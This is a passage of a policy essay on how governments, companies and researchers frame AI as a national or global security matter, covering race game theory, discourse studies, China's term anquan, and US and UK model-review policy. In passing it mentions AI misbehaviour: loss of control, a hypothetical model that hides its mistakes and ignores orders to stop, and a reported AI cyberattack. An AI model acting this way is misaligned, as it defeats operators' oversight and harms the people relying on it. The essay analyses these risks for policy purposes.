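Futerman uses Sears's thesis to argue that "Situational Awareness" is dangerous as well as mistaken. The argument has five premises, and readers, chiefly Stephen Clare, answered several of them in the comments.

1. Futerman starts from the Copenhagen School's view that nothing is a security matter by nature, and imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten of the neighbouring country's citizens a year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb it, though the neighbour might well bomb a missile site that had killed five. On this view, Aschenbrenner is helping to bring about the contest that he predicts. Clare replied that Futerman treats the choice as one between narratives and leaves out incentives. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, governments may compete for it whatever anyone writes.

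2. Aschenbrenner treats the nation as the thing to protect. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay against six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, and three refer to a race with China. Clare answered that for Aschenbrenner national security is a means of protecting humanity's future, and that he wants a free society to lead because he doesn't know which values are right. Futerman said that the motive makes no difference to the effects. That seems correct for a theory about which measures people come to accept, although word counts are weak evidence of what a long essay argues.

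3. National framings have a bad record with dangers to all of humanity. This premise rests on Sears and is only as strong as his cases.

4. Once a government regards AI as a matter of national survival, it stops considering the safer options, such as a pause or a single international project. Futerman doubts that it would slow down even with a comfortable lead, and notes that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed. Clare pointed to a passage in which Aschenbrenner does consider a safety treaty and calls it "fanciful", because either side could too easily break out of it and race ahead. Futerman conceded that he had missed the passage, but thought that so important a dismissal needed more argument.

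5. Experts can influence which framing wins. Scientists did so over the ozone hole and nuclear winter, though the physicists who wanted international control of the atomic bomb lost to advocates of national security. Futerman thinks that AI safety researchers are better placed, since they have money and some already hold influential posts.

Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner is too dismissive of international cooperation. But he added that a critic has to compare dangers, because cooperation that later collapses could also do harm, for instance by spreading the technology or entrenching authoritarian rule. Another reader asked what would be left if governments did not agree on a pause or a shared view of the threat. One answer in Futerman's essay is ordinary politics, through which governments can adopt technical standards, tests for dangerous abilities and legal duties without declaring anything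 a matter of survival.

Futerman also says that the argument will not convince someone who firmly believes that states can hardly cooperate, that engineers can solve the problem of controlling AI fairly easily, and that an American lead would produce the best future. Aschenbrenner seems to believe all three. He expects the lead to allow perhaps six extra months of safety research at the critical moment, and thinks this could be enough. Futerman shows that Aschenbrenner has not ruled out the alternatives. Showing that they would work is a further step, and Futerman says the essay is not a full defence of them.

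### How a race could endanger the country that wins it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make an argument that is easier for a sceptical reader to accept, because it keeps the national framing. They argue that a race to superintelligence fails even by the standard of national security. For the sake of argument, they grant Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and they assume that states understand this and put their own survival first.

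If so, China might attack an American project before it was finished, as "Superintelligence Strategy" also warned a few months later. Katzke and Futerman add that the United States could escape this danger in only three circumstances. China might not have understood what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that uses so much electricity and employs so many well-known researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither country would have a lead to use for safety work.

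Better protection against spies does not solve the problem. If China can steal the research, it will keep pace, and if it cannot, it has more reason to use force.

An American project that avoided war could still lose control of what it built. A system that can defeat the world's armed forces is just as dangerous to its owner if the owner cannot direct it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely in the scenario advocates of racing assume. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that no rival can catch up or interfere in time. Methods of control would have to improve just as fast, but competition would draw people and money away from developing them.

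Even an AI system that stays under human control could destroy what the race was meant to protect, because the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as well as over China. They would also have built it quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their example, read to fit their definition, gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

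On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine. This low threshold helps to explain why the shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), claims that the worse a race would be, the more flaws states can tolerate in their checks on each other.

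But the numbers are assumptions. If racing alone were worth 9 points, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, and the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. A government that wants only to be safe may well value sole possession at 2, but one that wants supremacy may value it far more. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman also expect intelligence agencies to distinguish a superintelligence project easily from civilian AI. That is doubtful, because the most capable systems are commercial products and companies train them in ordinary commercial data centers.

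Katzke and Futerman also point out that a state may face a threat to itself alone that is more likely than a threat to all of humanity. Sears had argued that states that care about survival ought to remove any threat to humanity, because it is automatically a threat to every nation. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States refrains. If the U.S. government regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build, because 10 percent is less than 20.

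If China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, American restraint would be safer for humanity, with a 2 percent risk of extinction compared with 10 percent if the United States went ahead. Going ahead would halve the danger to the nation but make human extinction five times as likely.

### Whether safety advocates are securitizing too

People who warn that AI could kill everyone also speak about survival. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published in 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization because it presents AI as an existential threat and compares it with dangers that have led to exceptional measures.

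This classification seems too strong. A government can make something a priority through its ordinary budget, and the statement does not propose suspending any rules. The statement is nearly the reverse of the USCC's recommendation, which called for exceptional measures without stating an existential threat.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued longer statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. In one of them, the signatories warn of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They propose more technical research together with a "prudent international governance regime", which they expect to reduce most of the risk while preserving the benefits. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this risk-based macrosecuritization. The danger described is as grave as in the CAIS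 statement, but governments routinely negotiate measures of this kind.

Some advocates go further and propose a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence or a single international project to build it. Whether these count as extraordinary measures depends on how governments would impose them. Parliaments can ban a technology through their usual procedures, and states can ban one by treaty, but bombing a data center in a country that refused to sign would break rules that otherwise apply. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells set a somewhat lower threshold. They think securitization would probably have to come before governments could register, monitor and control every AI above some level of ability. A duty only to report training runs and test results would resemble what regulators already require of drug makers and airlines.

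So some safety advocates are securitizing, and Wæver's worry about who benefits from the security label applies to them too. In the subtitle of *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a policy in Sears's spirit would safeguard humanity or globalise power. An authority charged with protecting everyone from AI would need access to data centers everywhere and a way to overrule governments that objected, and nobody could claim to be outside its jurisdiction. Appeals to humanity's survival can also lead to national measures. Two years after CAIS published its statement, Hendrycks co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", in which states protect humanity partly by threatening to sabotage each other.

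### An invented example

Whether a government aims to protect the nation or humanity can decide whether a safety review goes ahead, as an example with invented figures shows. A government is about to use a powerful new model. A review would cut the risk of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, but the delay would raise the chance of losing the race to a rival by 0.5 percentage points. If losing the race counts as a harm of 100, the delay adds an expected harm of 0.5. The review removes an expected harm equal to 1 percent of whatever harm the government assigns to an accident, so it is worthwhile only if the government sets that harm above 50.

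| Harm assigned to an accident | Benefit of the review | Cost of the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Reject the review |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No difference |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | Hold the review |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | Hold the review |

An official who chooses 20 probably imagines something like a major industrial disaster, which the country would survive. One who chooses 1,000 imagines the end of humanity, and to that official the review is worth twenty times its cost.

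But someone who cares only about the nation need not count an accident as 20. If an accident could destroy the country, it is at least as bad as losing the race, and counting it as 100 is enough to justify the review. Part of the disagreement between the two framings is therefore about a question of fact, how bad an accident could be. The rest is about values and appears when safety work takes longer. If the review raised the chance of losing by 3 percentage points, the expected harm from the delay would be 3. The official who counts an accident as 100 would then reject the review, while the one who counts it as 1,000 would still want it.

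Once an issue is fully securitized, officials stop making trade-offs. An official who treats losing the AI race as infinitely bad cannot justify any review that causes delay, while one who treats human extinction that way can justify any length of delay and any degree of surveillance to prevent it.

### Where the two framings agree

Some measures make sense whether a government wants to protect the nation or humanity. To explain when this happens, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use Buzan and Wæver's distinction between states fearing a shared threat and states fearing each other. National and global security claims support each other in the first case and conflict in the second.

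Protecting model weights can serve both the nation and humanity, even when the motive is rivalry. The US government might order AI companies to improve their defences purely to stop China from copying their best models. The same defences would keep those models from terrorists and criminals, which benefits China too. But Katzke and Futerman's point about espionage implies that very good security could make a rival more inclined to attack. In reply to a reader, Futerman was also unsure whether better security is desirable at all, since a country that expects its models to be stolen has less reason to race. Relying on theft to discourage racing is risky, because the thief might be a terrorist group that no treaty binds.

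Biological misuse is a clearer case. A government that fears an AI-assisted attack on its own population might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would also make people in other countries safer, and no rival would lose anything. Governments also share an interest in keeping such weapons from private groups, since none wants to lose its monopoly on force.

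The history of biological weapons suggests that national measures can help bring about international ones. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recount that states first dismantled their programmes out of national self-interest, and that the United States gave up its own partly to keep adversaries from acquiring similar weapons. Governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which Sears counts as a partial success, only afterwards. But the convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly continued a large weapons programme after signing it.

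## Who has accepted the security claim

The claim that AI is a matter of survival succeeds only if an audience accepts both the threat and the extraordinary measures proposed to meet it. Someone who believes that China is a dangerous rival in AI but still wants every AI law to pass through Congress after open debate has accepted only the threat. Researchers have mostly studied what speakers write about AI and security, because these texts are much easier to collect than evidence of what audiences accepted.

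### What counting words can show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded their 25 American texts, whose press items came from CNN and *The New York Times*, for themes from securitization theory. They revised their initial list of codes to thirty after a first reading and counted how often each occurred. "Security" was the most frequent, with 1,367 codings, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255.

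They then compared the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which they cite in its 2019 interim version, with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023:

| Share of all codings in the document | Commission's report | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

"Risk" alone made up 42.24 percent of the codings in Biden's order, while the commission's report refers to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the type of office, since defence and security bodies tend to use threat framing and civilian departments tend to use risk framing. They left open whether the president's politics also matter. Most of the threat-oriented texts date from Donald Trump's first term, but there were few documents to compare, and an order that Trump signed in 2020 used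 the milder language.

These figures are good evidence that American officials describe AI in at least two ways, and that the choice depends partly on where they work. They are weaker evidence that anyone is advocating exceptional measures. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service has one of the most military profiles, with "militarization" accounting for 43.7 percent of codings, about four times the commission's share. Yet the service briefs members of Congress and does not recommend policies. Its report discusses armed forces a great deal because it covers AI and national security, so a high count may show only what a document is about.

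The study also includes no texts from the audience for these claims. All 25 texts come from people making or reporting the claims, so they do not show how many people believe them.

### Shared words in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) assume that the United States, the European Union and China have all securitized AI, and ask why their rules still differ so much. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction, they used a program to record which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 words or set phrases, then built a network linking terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict.

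They measured the strength of an association with normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

$$NPMI(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. For example, if two words each occur in 10 percent of windows and occur together in 5 percent, their score is about 0.54.

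Guo and Zhang also used two measures of a term's importance. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms in the network that a term is linked to. Eigenvector centrality is high when those linked terms are themselves well connected, and Guo and Zhang used it to find the procedures or subjects around which governing is organized.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
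| Highest degree centrality | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generated content" (0.484) |
| Closest companion of "safety" (NPMI) | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |

In Guo and Zhang's interpretation, European officials treat AI as a product that someone must certify before sale, American officials as a technical system whose failures each sector manages for itself, and Chinese officials as a service that must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different things. Two delegations that both endorse "AI safety" may therefore have agreed on very little.

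The European result is solid, since "health" and "safety" share 715 windows, but the American result is weak. A word normally falls into 15 successive windows each time it occurs, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows in the American texts, so the association that supposedly defines the American idea of safety seems to rest on a single use of the word. The same is true of "reliability", which came second. "Safety" itself occurs only 26 times in the American collection, compared with 154 times in the European one.

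The choice of texts also matters. Guo and Zhang list 49 American terms, none of which refers to China, an adversary or defence, although Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found one American report full of all three. The European collection has a similar bias because, as Lingevičius notes, the EU's AI policy leaves out military uses. Guo and Zhang mostly measured the language of certification, sector rules and content labelling, which is ordinary politics by the Copenhagen School's standard. Their finding that the jurisdictions have different priorities despite using the same words is plausible, but their evidence does not support the premise that all three have securitized AI.

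### One word for safety and security in China

The Chinese term in the table, *anquan*, covers both "safety" and "security". As a rule of thumb, Zhao (2026) writes in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in its surroundings may do to the system. According to Zhao, Chinese engineers understand this difference but have no easy way to record it with their current vocabulary. Suppose a carmaker argues that its self-driving system handles every known hazard, but an attacker could invalidate that argument by planting a false software update. Reviewers whose documents list only "*anquan* problems" may recheck the hazard analysis and never ask about attackers. Zhao proposes that engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security.

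Translators from Chinese sometimes write "safety/security" rather than choose one word. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, gave a 2025 Chinese research report the English title "AI Safety/Security Governance". Another newsletter, AI Safety in China, used both words for the oversight that China promised in its revised Cybersecurity Law that October.

The ambiguity of *anquan* is a serious problem for measuring acceptance. A company that supports *anquan* rules may be worried about faulty products, hackers, the survival of Communist Party rule, or all of these. Guo and Zhang found that *anquan* appeared near "stability" but also near "evaluation" and "rights".

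The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a standards body under China's internet regulator released in September 2025, has the same mixture of political content and safety risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it, including loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The drafters suggest "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer think the drafters wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the regulator released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations the week after. That makes it a more credible guide to official thinking, but it is not binding, and control of political content has driven the binding rules so far. China Media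 Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading too much agreement into such texts, because key parts of the Chinese state's view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

The framework on its own looks like risk management, but Chinese leaders have also made a broader security claim about AI. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) identifies the intended audience as local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. He argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize these groups, and that old anxieties about technological backwardness and regime security make the claim more persuasive. He also warns that such a campaign could become techno-nationalist and inward-looking, and so damage the industry it is meant to strengthen.

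China's local governments were hard to persuade of the security claim. In 2017 Beijing told them to build up new AI industries, in a national plan that stressed competitiveness and national security. According to *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025), many took this as permission to compete with one another for growth. As a result, China fell behind its semiconductor target, which was to supply 70 percent of its own needs by 2025. Estimates in 2024 put the figure at 30 percent. From 2022 the central government took more direct control, and in July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly criticized local officials for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

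Local officials had apparently repeated the security claim without changing their priorities. Bartley concludes that securitization in China is now proving effective, and local governments and private firms do follow central policy more closely. It is harder to tell whether they believe the claim, because in a one-party state an official who privately doubts it will usually behave much like one who believes it until the central government stops enforcing it.

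### American officials

The USCC addressed its AGI recommendation to Congress, the audience with the legal power to grant long contracts and fund a crash programme. The clearest later trace of the idea is a faint one in presidential policy. In November 2025, Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project but did not adopt the goal of AGI. Advice on restricting China's access to technology has had more effect. Bartley writes that Congress passed legislation acting on the National Security Commission's 2021 call for "choke points" against Chinese progress. Congress had thus accepted rivalry with China as a reason for policy, and it needed only ordinary legislation to do so.

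Trump's statements are harder to interpret, because he is both an audience for claims about AI and the person best placed to make them. On September 14, 2026, he responded to technology leaders who had asked for more government oversight. In posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". He said that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

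That plainly refuses the claim made on behalf of humanity. His administration had already refused the international form of that claim in 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI, as AI Safety in China reported.

It is less clear whether Trump has accepted the national claim. He constantly cites China as a reason, but *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists "a race with China that America is currently winning" among AI's attractions for him. Like the National Security Commission's final report, that description concerns leadership rather than survival. In these posts, Trump also cited China to explain why the government should not make new rules. Declining to regulate an industry suspends no existing rule, so it is not an extraordinary measure on the stricter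 standard, even if it affects the chances of a safety law.

The remark about a strong president suggests the opposite. Trump also wrote that his administration had stopped the AI company Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models. Trump called the danger a hoax but offered his own judgment as the protection against it, so he rejected published rules but not the use of state power. This is close to Wæver's worry that security claims leave the final decision to those in office.

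On October 4, three weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, would help lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Trump promised that the force would consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

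Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy suggests that Trump regards it as a security matter, but it does not show that anyone has agreed to an exception to the normal rules. The force's stated aim is leadership, and it will consult people well beyond the security services. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have or who would oversee it. Without known powers, it has not yet set any rule aside. If it acquires powers without a public decision, the choice of leader will matter much more.

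Trump put American leadership first in both the posts and the announcement of the new force. American officials accept the rivalry almost without argument, but they have only partly accepted that survival justifies suspending rules, and they mostly leave that acceptance unstated. It is more likely to appear in decisions about particular companies than in speeches.

### AI companies

Company leaders have made security claims of both kinds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that democracies should use AI to achieve military superiority, but in September 2026 he published an essay asking for slower AI development. ABC News reports that he cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and a July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, another AI company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Sam Altman, the head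 of OpenAI, agreed that development should be paced and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted the government to help with international coordination.

In this sentence, Altman rejects the central step in the race argument, that a rival's progress justifies otherwise unacceptable risks, but he does not reject competition with China itself. Both men asked for government oversight and coordination, which states can arrange by law and treaty, so their statements resemble the risk framing of the scientists' declarations more than a demand for emergency powers.

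Other people in the industry disagree. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown, and he took a call from Trump on stage in which they agreed there was too much alarm. Basu reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" and, with his podcast co-hosts, suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated campaign. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would request regulation that could bankrupt them. They may be frightened. They may also expect strict rules to burden smaller competitors more, or hope to share responsibility for accidents with the government.

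Companies also have incentives in the other direction. A chipmaker loses sales if its customers slow down, and a company that presents itself as a national asset may find it easier to win contracts and avoid restrictions. Statements made under such incentives are weak evidence of what a company believes, whichever position they support. Stronger evidence would be a company giving something up, for example by delaying a profitable model because of a danger, or by accepting government control of its research because of China.

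Talk of an AI race can also reach people whom the speaker did not mean to persuade. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that such rhetoric is aimed at the American security and regulatory establishment, but Chinese leaders hear it too. If they believe that falling behind means permanent subjugation, they will naturally try to catch up. Events after the release of ChatGPT fit part of this argument. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), the product's success made Chinese officials anxious about losing the competition and about the regime's ideological control. They tightened regulation of generative AI while pushing domestic development. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, then alarmed Americans. Each country was responding to the other's technology as well as its words, so these reactions can't be attributed to rhetoric alone. Still, the Chinese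 government may have done more to make the American security claim convincing than any American audience did, even though it never consented to that claim.

The leading American AI firms have accepted the security claim selectively. Their leaders invoke competition with China when it supports what they want to build, but the two most prominent leaders have publicly denied that it excuses recklessness. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump announced the force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, so those companies are also well placed to influence what it becomes.

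### The American public

Trump's "hoax" posts came at a time of public unease about AI. ABC News described AI as a new political liability, and Basu writes that the latest warnings had spread rapidly on social media the week before. But someone can worry about AI without supporting secrecy or emergency powers, and may want nothing more drastic than a testing law.

Unease about AI also does not prove that the public has rejected the race with China. A person can think that AI is developing too fast and still want the United States to remain ahead. A poll that tested acceptance would have to present a trade-off, by asking whether the government should skip a safety test, or keep its results secret, if following the usual rules would let China take the lead. Researchers could also ask two randomly chosen groups that question, after giving one group a passage about the race to read. The difference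 between the groups' answers would measure how much the framing itself can change people's views, which a poll of general attitudes cannot do.

The public is a political audience in Wertman and Kaunert's sense, so its consent matters only if leaders think they need it. A president can create a task force, and an agency can restrict a company, without asking voters.

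## What the security framing does to safety review

Governments can also change how they test AI models without asking voters, and the British and American governments have both done so on security grounds. Safety is about a system's own faults, while security is about an adversary, a distinction that the Chinese word *anquan* blurs. A hospital has a safety problem if its AI model misreads a chart and recommends a fatal dose, and a security problem if a hacker altered the model to recommend that dose.

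Some dangers of advanced AI do not fit well under either "safety" or "security." If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the model has not malfunctioned and nobody has attacked it, but officials usually call this a security matter because there is an adversary. Loss of control, in which a model does things its operators did not intend and cannot stop, counts as a safety matter, although a model that breaks into other computers on its own looks much like an intruder to the owners of those computers.

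A security argument can lead officials to put a system into use without a safety review it would once have had to pass. It can also lead them to narrow a review to dangers that an adversary might exploit, or to move it from a civilian office to a security agency, which may change what the reviewers look for and who learns the results. Officials may also create a review where none existed, because a danger worries them only once it is framed as a security problem. One decision can have several of these effects.

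### A new name for Britain's institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that national security and protection from crime would continue to drive the government's approach to AI, and that the new name better described what the institute's staff had always worked on. His examples were AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

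Kyle said that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which his department handled elsewhere. If that had always been true, the institute lost little. But when someone is refused a loan because a model is biased, the harm comes from a fault in the system and involves no adversary. An institute defined by security has little reason to look for such faults.

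Loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. Kyle cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come "from the models themselves", and he called the institute critical to dealing with them. He also said it would test open and closed models from any country. In 2026 a law firm's briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues), still described the institute as testing frontier models for both safety and security risks before release. That July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the institute had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart. OpenAI and Anthropic had both listed vulnerabilities the institute found in their latest models.

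Politics may explain the new name better than any change in the danger. Earlier that month, US Vice President J. D. Vance had said in a speech that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). The British institute's work has narrowed slightly at most, and it still does most of what its old name described.

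### How a hacking model led to a review

The Trump administration's interest in reviewing models grew out of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and limited its release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Until then the administration had shown little interest in federal oversight of AI, and Trump had repealed many of President Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office.

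By May, officials had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had called the president that morning. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that the country was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The draft "could have been a blocker", he said, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). One of Frazier and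 Rozenshtein's sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the May draft "nearly identical", but *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Bond and Shivaram, 2026) reported one important change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

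There were reasons to shorten the review period. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft but conceded that companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not. They also doubted that the government had enough staff, since companies had recently released six models within three months. A shorter period may therefore persuade more companies to take part, but it also gives reviewers less time to find faults that appear only after long use.

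### What the order covers

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), companies can submit models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Public release may come later, whereas early press reports, including Bond and Shivaram's, counted the 30 days back from public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer the government two days.

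Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could have a model assessed, give the government early access to it and help choose the trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence or permit. The White House finalized the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

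The word "safety" does not occur in the order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security since Biden's order of 2023. It gives making AI follow human values as an example of safety and protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security. The security example covers only part of the new policy, because the NSA is also supposed to find out what a model could do to other people's computers.

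The review is narrow. Suppose a company has two new models. One is expert at hacking but does exactly what its operators tell it. The other can barely hack, but it hides its mistakes and keeps working after its operators tell it to stop. Only the first could become a covered frontier model. This gap would matter less if the models that are hardest to control were also the best at hacking. That is plausible, since a model outside human control could do far more damage if it could break into other systems. But a model can do harm without hacking, for instance by giving a doctor or a general false information.

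The White House defended the narrow scope in a statement that O'Brien quotes. It said it was not overseeing all new models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that dangerous models could escape review if the criteria were too narrow, developers declined to take part, or the review was too short.

Whether the order created a new review is partly a matter of definition. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, was already testing frontier models under voluntary agreements. Its latest agreements, reported in ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Levi and colleagues trace the approach to 2023, when the Biden White House persuaded leading companies to promise to test models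 for safety and security before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the Trump administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

The classified test of hacking ability and the NSA's role were new, however. The security argument also persuaded an administration that had little patience with arguments about safety. Bessent and others took the cyber danger seriously enough to revive the order within two weeks, even though one source had told reporters the May draft was "just something doomers wanted". Companies could still release any model without permission, so the order set aside no existing rule, unlike the export directive the administration issued against Anthropic's models that same month.

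### From a civilian office to the NSA

The order also moved authority over testing towards the security agencies. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the order mentions only as a body to consult. In August, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was taking on a central role in evaluating advanced models.

CAISI has kept testing, but with less influence. According to Transformer, it has about $15 million this year and some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but neither the government nor the companies have to listen to it. In April the White House removed its newly chosen head after four days, partly because of hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

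There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Its staff know how foreign governments break into computers, and a public test of hacking ability could help attackers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised the agency's expertise in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) but asked the administration to let CAISI continue its own work alongside the NSA. He noted that CAISI had warned developers in its reports about security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models, so its civilian work also helped the United States in its rivalry with China.

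The main weakness is that nobody outside the group can check the result. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. It also calls for published criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

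Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" such discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The NSA also has its own interest in advanced AI. Defense One describes it as trying harder to obtain and deploy the technology, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks may value the abilities it is supposed to examine for danger. That strengthens the case for a second opinion, though it doesn't make the NSA's judgments wrong.

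### The Pentagon's "blockers"

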